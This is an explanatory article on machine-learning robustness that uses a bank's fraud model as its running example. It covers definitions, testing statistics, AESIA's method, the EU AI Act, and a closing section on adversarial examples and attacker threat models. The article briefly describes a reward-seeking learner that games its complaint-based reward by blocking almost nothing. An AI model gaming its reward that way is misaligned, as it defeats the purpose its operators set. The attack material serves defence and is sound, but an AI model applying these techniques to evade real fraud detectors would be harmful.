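# Keeping machine learning systems robust: adversarial attacks, user error, drift, and the role of documentation

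## What robustness means and what undermines it

Robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps its required performance when inputs, users or surroundings are worse than, or different from, those its builders designed it for. Such a system's behaviour comes largely from patterns in example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People usually judge it by the tests its builders run before release, but robustness concerns what happens afterwards, when a criminal studies the system, a clerk misreads its output or customers change their habits. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be robust, but the word has no settled meaning. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) called the robustness of medical models ambiguous and often overlooked, and collected 274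 records to identify which types of robustness researchers had studied.

### Training, testing and deployment

Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments. Its engineers collect past payments, recording the amount, hour, merchant, country and account age for each, and label each one as fraudulent or legitimate. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn a payment's description into a fraud score. A loss function assigns a penalty to every wrong answer, and the algorithm looks for parameters that make the average penalty over all the examples small. The engineers then test the model on payments they held back from training. If the results satisfy them, they deploy the model to score live payments, and the bank blocks any payment whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Most models are not updated after deployment, so their parameters continue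 to reflect only the data they were trained on.

The bank's model scores 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. It blocks 160 of the frauds and misses 40. It also blocks 998 of the 99,800 legitimate payments. With 1,038 wrong decisions, its accuracy is 98.96 per cent, lower than the 99.8 per cent that a program would reach by blocking nothing. The bank therefore tracks other figures: the share of frauds caught (80 per cent), the share of legitimate payments wrongly blocked (1 per cent), and the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent (160 of 1,158, about one in seven).

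Suppose the engineers had measured the 80 per cent on a test set containing 10,000 frauds. The statistical uncertainty would be small, around 0.4 percentage points. A larger test set from the same months would reduce it further, but would only improve the estimate for those months. Applying the estimate to live use requires assuming that training data and later data come independently from the same distribution, which is how often each kind of input and outcome occurs. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe this assumption as the closed world. A kind of payment that never appears in the test set has no effect on the score.

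A model can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, repeats a well-known example in which an image model learned that grass predicts a cow. The shortcut works as long as the photographs show cows in fields, so the model will also do well on a test drawn from the same photographs. The bank's model might have learned a similar shortcut, such as that frauds happen at night, because one gang active in the training period worked at night. Ben Braiek and Khomh call the common result train-serving skew, where a model does well in development and badly in deployment. They treat good performance on familiar data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. That seems right, since there is no reason to expect a model that fails on last year's payments to do better on next year's.

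### What robustness is, and its neighbours

To make "performs well under changed conditions" specific enough to check, Ben Braiek and Khomh require a stated domain of changes that the model must withstand and a tolerance, the amount of performance it may lose. A model is then robust if no change within that domain reduces its performance by more than the tolerance. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make the same demand by asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and they argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system.

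Their comparison of two medical systems shows how differently robustness can be tested. Both systems used the same broad type of neural network to find disease in images. The kidney cancer researchers tested theirs with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Each team compared one measure of performance before and after the change and could report a result on "robustness", but neither result shows how well the system would handle the kind of change the other team tested.

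Published definitions differ most over how wide a range of changes a system should withstand. According to Tamponi and colleagues, an international technical report on neural networks describes robustness as keeping performance under any circumstances, which no system could demonstrate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, uses the milder phrase "a variety of circumstances". Guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, sets a more usable boundary by saying that a system should preserve its accuracy on inputs outside the training and validation data but inside the system's own domain. This domain, here called the operating domain, is the stated range of inputs, users and conditions for which the system is meant to work. If a bank's fraud model gives nonsense when fed mortgage applications, it is outside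 its operating domain, and the failure should not count against its robustness in the ordinary sense. NIST still asks that a system in an unexpected setting keep potential harm to people low. The fraud model might do this by rejecting the mortgage application with an error message instead of returning a confident score.

Researchers disagree over whether a bad model can be robust. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of image models, defines robustness as consistency between training and test results, so a model that does very poorly on both still qualifies. One common score also allows this. It divides accuracy on altered data by accuracy on the original data, so a value of 1 means no accuracy was lost. The program that blocks no payments scores exactly 1, because disguising a payment cannot change its decision. This is a coherent measure of stability, which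 a researcher comparing training methods may want to measure on its own. But it is useless to anyone who must run a system, which is why the definition at the start refers to *required* performance.

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a given set of cases, while robustness is how much of the required performance remains when the cases get worse. Reliability is harder to separate from robustness. NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Because the definition depends on the conditions given, the fraud model is unreliable if it crashes in ordinary use or returns different scores for the same payment, however it performs under attack. The reference entry *Robustness*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, also treats failure in normal operation as a matter of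 reliability. AESIA, however, notes that robustness is often considered a sub-characteristic of reliability.

Security means protecting a system and its information from people who have no right to use or change them. Someone who copies the bank's customer records has breached its security, but the model still scores every payment correctly. A fraudster can make the model fail without breaking into anything, by choosing purchase amounts that it tends to pass. Security and robustness overlap when an attacker targets the model's outputs, so NIST lists altered inputs and poisoned training data among security concerns.

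Resilience is the ability to recover from failure. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) distinguishes it from robustness by the kind of problem the system faces. A robust system keeps its predictions accurate on noisy or hostile data, while a resilient one resumes work after a hardware failure or a software bug. The bank's scoring service is resilient if, when it goes down, a simple backup rule takes over within a minute. Usage of this term also varies. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues count recovery procedures, along with prevention, as one of two ways to secure robustness, and their example is a support chatbot that hands a question to a human when it is unsure. A bank would want both properties, and it matters little which one the handover is filed under, provided that somebody has tested it.

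### Leslie's harsh conditions and the three families

David Leslie's guide for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, covers robustness more broadly than much of the technical literature, which treats it as a matter of data alone. The guide, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), states the goal of robustness as a system that works "reliably and accurately under harsh conditions", and names three such conditions.

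Adversarial intervention is deliberate interference. An attacker may alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong, or may tamper with the training data. Implementer error is a mistake by a person who deploys the system or acts on its outputs. The third condition, "skewed goal-execution by an automated learner", occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward that its designers have defined. The system may learn to get the reward in a way that causes harm. If the bank let its model adjust its own threshold and rewarded it for a low number of customer complaints, the model could get a high reward by blocking almost nothing.

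These conditions lead to three families: attack, user error and drift. Attack carries over unchanged, but user error widens from implementers to everyone who operates, configures or relies on the system. Leslie's guide describes attacks, poisoned data and misdirected learners at some length in its list of risks to security and robustness, but omits human mistakes. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) supplies a reason to include them. Alongside resistance to unfamiliar data, it recognises an older engineering sense of robustness, the ability to function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions, and people in a hurry regularly enter invalid inputs. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues give the example of automatic braking in cars, where the driver normally brakes but the car should still avoid the collision when the driver fails to.

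The third family departs from Leslie more openly. Drift is a change, after release, in the data a system receives or in what counts as the right answer. Leslie discusses it as a threat to accuracy and reliability, because a frozen model keeps applying old patterns to a population that has changed. But a changed population is also a different environment from the one the builders designed for, so drift falls within the definition of robustness used here. Ben Braiek and Khomh also count gradual drift among the changes that a robust model must withstand. Leslie's skewed learner belongs in the same family because in both cases the match between model and task decays during use, without an attacker or a user's mistake. In a learning system, the model changes as well as the world, and its own outputs may contribute to the change: if the bank retrains on recent payments, it never finds out whether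 the payments it blocked were honest. One drawback of this grouping is that a reward-seeking learner can go wrong quickly even when the world is stable, and advice about slow change will not help in that case.

The families need separate treatment because the failures arise in different ways. An attacker deliberately searches for weaknesses. If one payment in a million has a combination of features that defeats the model, ordinary customers will hardly ever produce it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it repeatedly, and can look for another when the bank closes the gap. The bank can therefore learn very little about its exposure to attack from how rare a weakness is in normal traffic.

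Unlike attackers, people who make mistakes are not searching for weaknesses in the system, so the frequency of their mistakes is informative. The bank can count how often analysts misread a score. But these mistakes are seldom independent. A badly labelled screen misleads all its users in the same direction, so a design fault can cause many errors even when no one intends harm.

Drift usually happens without a single event that anyone could report. Payments change little from one day to the next, and the difference shows only over months. The bank also learns about missed fraud late, because a customer may take weeks to dispute a charge, and until then the missed fraud looks like a correct decision in the records. Drift is often slow, but Leslie warns that it can be rapid.

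Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, point out that attackers as well as natural change can shift the data. When the bank's catch rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the bank cannot tell from the figure alone whether a gang has worked out the threshold or shoppers have started paying in a new way. The cause matters because retraining on fresh data may solve the problem if shoppers have changed how they pay, but a gang will adapt to the retrained model.

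A gang could test the bank's system with small purchases on stolen cards to learn which amounts and times of day get through, then keep to those. An analyst could treat every blocked payment as proof of fraud, although six in seven are legitimate, and close the accounts of honest customers. Customers could move to a new payment app whose ordinary transfers resemble the frauds of earlier years, so that the number of wrongful blocks rises month by month. An engineer could leave without having recorded why one group of merchants has a stricter threshold, and a successor could remove it as a mistake. Losing that knowledge weakens the bank's defence against the other three dangers, so record-keeping is part of robustness even though an engineer's departure is not itself a harsh condition.

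### Average error and worst error

The difference between an attacker and ordinary bad luck has an exact form. *Does Order Matter* (2026), a theoretical paper on robust learning, defines two kinds of loss, and averaging each of them gives two measures of a model's error:

R₀(f) = E[ (f(X) − Y)² ]

Rᵨ(f) = E[ max over x̃ in Bᵨ(X) of (f(x̃) − Y)² ]

X is an input, here the list of numbers that describes one payment. Y is the correct answer, a number between −1 and 1, here 1 for a fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment. The model is f, and f(X) is its output. The loss is the squared difference between f(X) and Y, which is 0 for a perfect answer and 4 for a completely wrong one. E is the average over pairs (X, Y) drawn from P, the distribution of payments and their outcomes, so R₀ is the average loss on payments as they arrive.

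The second line adds an opponent. Bᵨ(X) is the set of all inputs within a distance ρ (the Greek letter rho) of X, and x̃ is any one of them. The opponent picks the allowed alteration that hurts the model most for each payment, and the average is taken over these worst cases. (The paper uses "sup", for supremum, to cover cases where no single alteration is the worst.) Y stays the same because the alteration is assumed not to change the truth. For example, a theft split into smaller sums is still theft. When ρ is zero, the two measures are equal. Otherwise, Rᵨ can never be lower than R₀, because the opponent can always leave the payment unchanged.

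Distance is hard to apply to payments, because a fraudster can choose the amount but cannot make a new account ten years old. A list of changes that the attacker can make is a more natural choice than Bᵨ(X). Suppose fraudsters can shift the amount and the hour, and that such a shift would bring the score below the threshold for 100 of the 160 frauds blocked each day. Suppose also that legitimate customers change nothing. The model still catches 80 per cent of frauds on payments as they come, but in the worst case it catches only 60 of 200, or 30 per cent. The error rate over all payments rises only from 1.04 to 1.14 per cent, because frauds are such a small share of the traffic. A bank that tracked overall accuracy would barely notice the drop in frauds caught, which is a good reason to settle the "robustness of what" before measuring anything.

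Average error and worst-case error both have drawbacks as training targets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a spectrum from models trained for the average case, which are accurate but brittle, to models trained for the worst case, which are robust but overly conservative. For the bank, an overly conservative model could mean more honest customers turned away at the till. The paper places probabilistic robustness between the two, requiring the model to be right with high probability over the allowed changes instead of under every one. This suits typing errors and noisy data, where nobody is choosing the worst change, better than it suits fraud, where a determined fraudster will look for the few changes that still cause errors.

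Neither formula fully covers the other two families. Drift replaces P with a different distribution, so an error measured under the old P does not change as the live system deteriorates. A mistyped amount is a changed input and fits the scheme, but an analyst who misunderstands a correct score makes an error outside f. Even for attacks, the maximum in Rᵨ can seldom be found, because for most modern models the search for the most damaging alteration is an optimisation problem with no guarantee of reaching the true worst case. A tester can therefore prove a weakness by finding an alteration that works, but cannot conclude from a failed search that the model has none.

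## Setting robustness requirements and testing against them

A failed search for weaknesses does not show that a model has none, so a team has to decide beforehand what evidence it will accept. AESIA published a six-step method for this in its robustness guide of December 2025. The guide is not legally binding. AESIA wrote it to help companies prepare for the AI Act while official European standards remain unfinished, and it warns providers that they may have to adapt the details to their own system. The steps are:

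1. Set the robustness requirements and choose the metrics that will measure them.
2. Plan experiments that can show whether the system meets the requirements.
3. Run the experiments, recording the results, the datasets and the output values.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics chosen in step 1.
5. Interpret the results across all the experiments and over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, go back to whichever stage can correct the shortfall, and repeat.

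Most of the hard decisions fall in the first step.

### The operating domain and foreseeable misuse

Requirements start from the operating domain. For the bank's fraud model, this might be card payments in euros, between €1 and €10,000, from 30 listed countries, with the scores going to analysts who have had a day's training. The engineers also need to decide what happens outside those limits. AESIA expects a high-risk system to detect when it is outside its domain, and recital 75 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation.

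A narrow domain makes every later test easier to pass. If the engineers exclude accounts less than a month old, the test results will omit fraud on those accounts, but that fraud will still cost the bank money. Before accepting a domain, someone should therefore count how many of the payments the bank actually receives fall outside it.

AESIA also asks providers to include reasonably foreseeable misuse in the analysis. For example, an operations team might feed the model instant transfers because they arrive in the same file format. Engineers can test this case by sending transfers and checking that the system rejects them. A lending team might also use the fraud score to judge loan applicants. Engineers cannot test this in the same way, because the model would be returning a correct fraud score that is then used for the wrong purpose, so the bank needs to explicitly prohibit this use and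 control who can see the scores.

### Properties, metrics and thresholds

AESIA names five properties that a team may want to require. Reliability is the consistency of repeated estimates. Stability and sensitivity both concern how much the output may change when the input changes. Relevance is how much each input affects the output, and measuring it can reveal a shortcut, such as relying on the hour of the night. Reachability is whether a system that acts in several steps reaches the intended states and avoids the failure states.

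Stability and sensitivity are hard to tell apart. AESIA associates stability with tasks such as classification, and sensitivity with tasks that need a direct comparison with a known correct value, such as setting the dose in an insulin pump. But its worked example of sensitivity is a classifier. A team loses little by ignoring the labels, as long as it writes down which input may change, by how much, and how much the output may change as a result.

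A metric measures the property, and a threshold sets the value the metric must reach. (This threshold is a pass mark, separate from the score at which the bank blocks a payment.) Neither AESIA nor the AI Act can supply the right value, because it depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose an average missed fraud costs the bank €120 and the bank will tolerate losses of €6,000 a day. It can then miss 50 of its 200 daily frauds, so the model must catch at least 75 per cent. If the call centre can handle about 1,500 complaints a day from wrongly blocked customers, the model may block at most 1.5 per cent of the 99,800 legitimate payments. The bank should fix both figures before testing, because a team that has just measured 72 per cent will find it easy to justify a threshold of 70.

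### Local and global properties

AESIA's main example is a system that identifies false reports. The provider fears that a few keywords could make the system misclassify a report. It considers classifying a true report as false especially serious, because nobody would then handle the report properly. To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports from the verification data. It uses a broad collection of Spanish words to generate new versions of each report, with 5 per cent of the words changed at random. It then compares the system's output on the altered and original versions.

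In a 200-word report, the test replaces ten words at random. If the verdict flips, the system is unstable around that report. The test is easy to run, but it might remove "not" or the name of the accused. The correct answer could then change too, and the flip would not be an error. Somebody has to read a sample of the altered reports to see how often this happens. The provider should also calculate the flip rate separately for true and false reports, because the test uses equal numbers of each and the combined average will not reflect the mix in real use.

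This is a test of local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of particular inputs. Global robustness concerns every input in the valid range. For the bank, the two could look like this:

Local, at a payment x: d(x′) = d(x) for every x′ in B(x)

Global: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′) for every x and x′ in D

Here s(x) is the fraud score and d(x) the decision to block or pass. B(x) is the set of allowed small changes to x, for instance any amount within 5 per cent of the original. D is the whole operating domain, dist measures how far apart two payments are, and L is a fixed limit on how fast the score may change. If two payments differ only in amount and L is 0.001 per euro, a €10 difference can change the score by at most 0.01.

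The local property, that a small change to an input doesn't change the decision, cannot hold for every input. A model that blocks some payments and passes others has a border between the two, so it may pass a payment of €499.99 and block one of €500.00. A useful global property therefore limits how sharply the score changes, or requires that a particular kind of change never lowers it.

AESIA considers local and global robustness equally important for a high-risk system, but notes that local checks are more common because they are easier to specify. A local result covers only the inputs tested, so AESIA advises testing as extensively as possible across the domain. Global properties need a valid range for every input feature. Defining that range is manageable for an amount or an hour, but much harder for an image, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

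### Choosing the kind of test

AESIA allows statistical, empirical and formal methods, and expects most teams to combine them. A statistical test runs the system on many sampled cases and estimates a rate. It suits questions such as what share of frauds the model catches, if the engineers can sample from the conditions they care about. The draft ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* notes that statistical methods let testers explore a wide range of possible inputs and can reinforce any other kind of assessment.

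An empirical test involves running the system in a realistic situation and observing what happens. The bank could have six analysts work through a simulated Saturday in December with the model running. This would reveal problems that can't be found in a file of past payments, such as a queue of alerts too long for anyone to read.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. A second part of the ISO/IEC series, listed in Genorma's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, covers how to select and apply them. They are the only methods discussed here that can establish a global property. They suit models small enough to analyse and requirements that can be written as a formula, such as the limit on the score above. The requirement that a model not mistake a true report for a false one can't be written this way, because a report's words don't determine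 whether it is true.

In AESIA's second example, a system for employee promotions, the provider finds no suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical ones. It keeps separate validation data for each property and stores the record of every experiment with the version of the model tested. Its analysis uses two common measures, AUC and lift. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Lift is how many times more common positives are among the selected cases than among all cases. One in seven of the bank's blocked payments is fraudulent, compared with one in 500 of all payments, so the lift is about 69. Both measure how well a model ranks cases, so to assess robustness the provider has to compare them before and after a change in conditions.

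The tests should run on the system as the bank will install it. AESIA points out that compilers, which translate code for a particular machine, may rearrange calculations or reduce their numerical precision. It asks for identical validation and production environments, or for tools that can make them identical.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the engineers send the fraud system 300 independently chosen requests from outside its domain, and it correctly rejects every one. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

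p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, which also shows what stronger claims cost: a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

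The calculation depends on the trials being independent. If the engineers made their 300 requests by writing 30 and producing ten slight variants of each, the variants would tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the test would count as only 30 trials, and the bound would be nearer 10 per cent. The same applies to AESIA's altered reports, since testing a thousand versions of one report reveals very little about how the system handles others.

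For a catch rate, the engineers need a margin on both sides. If the model catches 320 of 400 test frauds, the measured rate is 80 per cent and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives about 4 points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 76 and 84 per cent. Halving the margin would take four times as many frauds. The bank should compare its threshold with the lower end of the interval: the result supports a requirement of 75 per cent but not one of 78, although 80 is higher than both.

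Neither bound holds against an attacker. Both assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the system will meet, but a gang that finds a rare flaw can keep using it. A random test of 300 payments has a 22 per cent chance of missing a flaw that affects one payment in 200. The 80 per cent catch rate has the same limit, because it was measured on frauds that gangs committed before the test, when they knew less about the model.

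Testing for attack needs testers who deliberately look for failures and try another approach when one is blocked. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance research, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that defences built for a fixed set of attacks often perform worse against attackers who adapt. They recommend always reporting performance separately for ordinary and attacked inputs.

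### Why one overall score is not enough

The same advice applies to ordinary conditions. Suppose the bank divides its 400 test frauds by the age of the account:

| Accounts | Frauds tested | Frauds caught | Catch rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 360 | 306 | 85% | ±4 points |
| New | 40 | 14 | 35% | ±15 points |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% | ±4 points |

The overall catch rate passes the 75 per cent threshold even though the model misses most of the fraud on new accounts. The overall rate also depends on the share of frauds that involve new accounts. If that share rose to half, the overall rate would fall to 60 per cent, even if the model and its catch rate for each group stayed the same.

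Combining the conditions into a single weighted index does not solve this, because whatever the weights, a good result under one condition can offset a bad one under another. That may be acceptable when the failures are interchangeable, as missed frauds of equal size roughly are to the bank. It is harder to accept when different people bear the failures, since a customer whose card fails abroad gains nothing from the model's good record at home.

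Separate scores have drawbacks too. The margin for new accounts is almost four times as wide as the overall one, and a team that checks 20 independent conditions at the 95 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. So the engineers should name the important conditions in the plan and collect enough cases for each. A surprising result in a group chosen afterwards is a reason to test again on fresh data.

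### Release, restrict or rework

With these results the bank has three choices. It can release the model as it is, if the model meets the threshold for every condition after allowing for the margin. It can rework the model, for instance by gathering more examples of fraud on new accounts. Or it can restrict the model to established accounts and send the rest to analysts. If new accounts make 2,000 payments a day and each review takes three minutes, the restriction adds 100 hours of work a day, so the bank may well decide to rework the model instead, or to put a low spending limit on new accounts.

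In AESIA's sixth step, the provider repeats the cycle until the system reaches its goal. Each repetition is another chance for an inadequate system to pass by luck. If every version falls just short of the requirement and has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, ten attempts with independent test data give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. Reusing the same test data is also a problem, because the engineers gradually fit the model to those cases. A sensible precaution is to keep a final batch of cases that nobody uses until the team has chosen its last version, and to record how many versions came before it.

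The thresholds still apply after release. AESIA wants the provider to give deployers, the organisations that use the system, ways to observe and report when robustness falls below the documented limits. If the provider cannot restore the guaranteed level, it should correct the documentation and notify the deployers.

### What practitioners report

There is little evidence about what practitioners do. For *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build or manage such systems, recruiting them through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and personal contacts. Of the 85 who consented, 33 finished the questionnaire and 30 had relevant experience.

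Of the 30 respondents, 19 listed silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without any error or warning, among their top five problems with models in live use. Data unlike the training data and lack of transparency came next, with 17 each, while nine respondents chose adversarial attacks. Nine of the 30 named testing a model inside a larger software system as one of their main difficulties when integrating models.

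Respondents most often noticed a malfunctioning model through user feedback, which 19 relied on, while 16 used monitoring tools. User feedback is poorly suited to catching silent failures. A customer will complain within minutes if the bank wrongly blocks their card, but a missed fraud may go unreported for weeks. When a model departs from normal behaviour, 21 respondents would retrain it, and one suggested undoing the recent change if possible.

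The survey used a convenience sample, and even in a random sample, 19 out of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The survey questions covered problems and remedies, not whether teams had written requirements, so the results cannot show how many teams follow anything like AESIA's method. They are still a reason to doubt that users will report failures that a team did not test for.

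### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life (paragraph 1). It also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (paragraph 2), and requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (paragraph 3).

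The fourth paragraph of Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. If a system keeps learning, its provider must control feedback loops, in which the system's outputs shape its later inputs. The fifth paragraph covers attackers who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including by poisoning training data or altering inputs. The article therefore addresses attacks and user error fairly explicitly, but it covers drift mainly through the general duty of consistent performance. It sets no numerical threshold.

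Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 probably does not apply to the bank's model as designed. If the lending team used the fraud score to judge applicants, the high-risk rules could apply, which is another reason to consider misuse at the start.

A 2026 amendment, identified as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 by Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the same dates. Legal consultant Andres Ojaver, quoted by the news agency Report in *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed until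 end* (2026), said slow work on harmonised standards was one reason for the delay.

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. According to the European Commission, once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise. A provider would then have much less need to argue over what an "appropriate level" of robustness means.

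AESIA's guide is out of date in naming the draft standard prEN 18229-2 as the future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness. The draft began under the title "Accuracy and robustness", and the entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from the Serbian standards institute ISS, gives 6 January 2026 as the end of a comment period. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the same number as a standard on transparency. The German standards institute DIN's project list, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for separate parts on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5).

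The change is easy to miss because DIN's 2026 entry for Part 2, which lists a draft edition dated January 2027, keeps the old title even though its summary describes transparency. Anyone who orders prEN 18229-2 for its robustness requirements will probably receive a transparency standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they aimed to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. Work on the robustness part began only in August and no draft is listed yet, so it is unlikely to meet that date. For now, providers therefore have to set their own thresholds and be ready to justify them.

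## Defending against inputs crafted to cause errors

Random tests reveal little about how a model will perform against an attacker who keeps searching for an input that causes an error. To prepare, the bank has to decide which kind of attacker to defend against, work out the strongest attack that attacker could make, and check that its defence still works when the attacker knows about it.

### The threat model

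A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' goals by the damage they do. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, for instance by sending inputs that take unusually long to process. An attack on integrity makes the system give the answers the attacker wants, as when a gang gets the bank to approve payments on stolen cards. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model.

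The taxonomy also lists six capabilities. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs that the finished model receives. Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, meaning that the attacker can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. Tampering with training data, parameters or code is poisoning and needs its own defences. A gang that only crafts payments needs control over its own inputs and, usually, query access.

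A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the system returns. Grey-box attackers fall in between, such as a former employee who remembers which features a fraud model uses but not its parameters.

The bank's threat model might read: "A gang wants us to pass payments on stolen cards. It can choose the amount, hour and merchant, but not the account's age or history. It learns whether each payment went through, but never sees the model's score. It has about 500 cards a month." This description is specific enough to test, but its assumptions could be wrong, so engineers should also run some white-box tests in case the gang learns more than they expect.

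Real attackers often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a trained model gets them wrong. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods that dominate research. More refined attacks might have fooled the detector completely and so not appeared among the uncertain pages, but the study is still a good reason to test simple tricks first. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition. Some people wore masks or showed pictures of somebody else.

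### How an adversarial example works

Suppose the bank uses a very simple model with three features, each rescaled to a similar range:

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃

Here x₁ is the amount, x₂ the age of the account and x₃ how late at night the payment arrives. The bank blocks any payment with a positive score. A fraudulent payment with x = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) scores 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30, so the bank blocks it.

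Now let an attacker change each feature by at most 0.1. The weights show which way to go. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, raising x₂ by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1, and lowering x₃ by 0.1 reduces it by 0.05. The total shift is 0.35, so the altered payment (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) scores −0.05 and goes through. In general, if every feature may change by up to ε (the Greek letter epsilon), the largest possible shift is

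ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) = 3.5ε

The decision flips once ε exceeds 0.30 / 3.5, or about 0.086.

Random changes of the same size are much less dangerous. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, there are eight combinations, and only the one above gets the payment through. The next most harmful leaves the score at 0.05. The gap widens quickly with more features. In a model with 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1, changing every feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 1.0, while random changes of that size typically shift it by about 0.03. An image has thousands of features, one for each colour value of each pixel, which helps explain why changes too small to see can cause an image model to make errors.

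The result also depends on how the engineers measure distance. The limit above, called an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) limit, applies to each feature separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the largest shift is 0.1 × √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 0.23, and the bank still blocks the payment. A claim that a model withstands changes "up to 0.1" is therefore incomplete without the distance measure.

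A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. The gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each feature changed slightly, takes the place of the weights. In 2013 two groups of researchers independently used gradients to find adversarial examples. A later method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, needs only one step, in which it moves every feature by the permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

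An attack that changes the input in one long step can overshoot, because it relies on slopes measured at the starting point. If the fraud score falls as the amount drops to €80 but rises again below that, a jump from €120 to €40 goes past the lowest score. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead, recalculating the slopes after each one and bringing the input back within the permitted limit if it goes outside. This finds stronger attacks than a single step does, though not always the strongest one.

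### What a fraudster can change and see

A fraudster cannot make the account older. In the three-feature model, this removes the 0.1 gained from x₂, so the fraudster can shift the score by at most 0.25. The score falls only to 0.05, and the bank still blocks the payment. A feature that is hard to fake can be more useful to the bank than its effect on ordinary accuracy suggests.

Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty in computer security, where researchers found that methods built for images often produced network traffic or other inputs that could not exist. An attacker has to find an alteration that works mathematically and can also be carried out. This helps the bank, but the bank should not rely on it too heavily, because the same taxonomy cites successful attacks on financial models that use tables of data.

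The gang cannot calculate a gradient either, since it sees only approvals and refusals. This slows the gang down but doesn't stop it, because researchers have methods that search for the border between approvals and refusals using the decisions alone. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the score is therefore a weak defence by itself.

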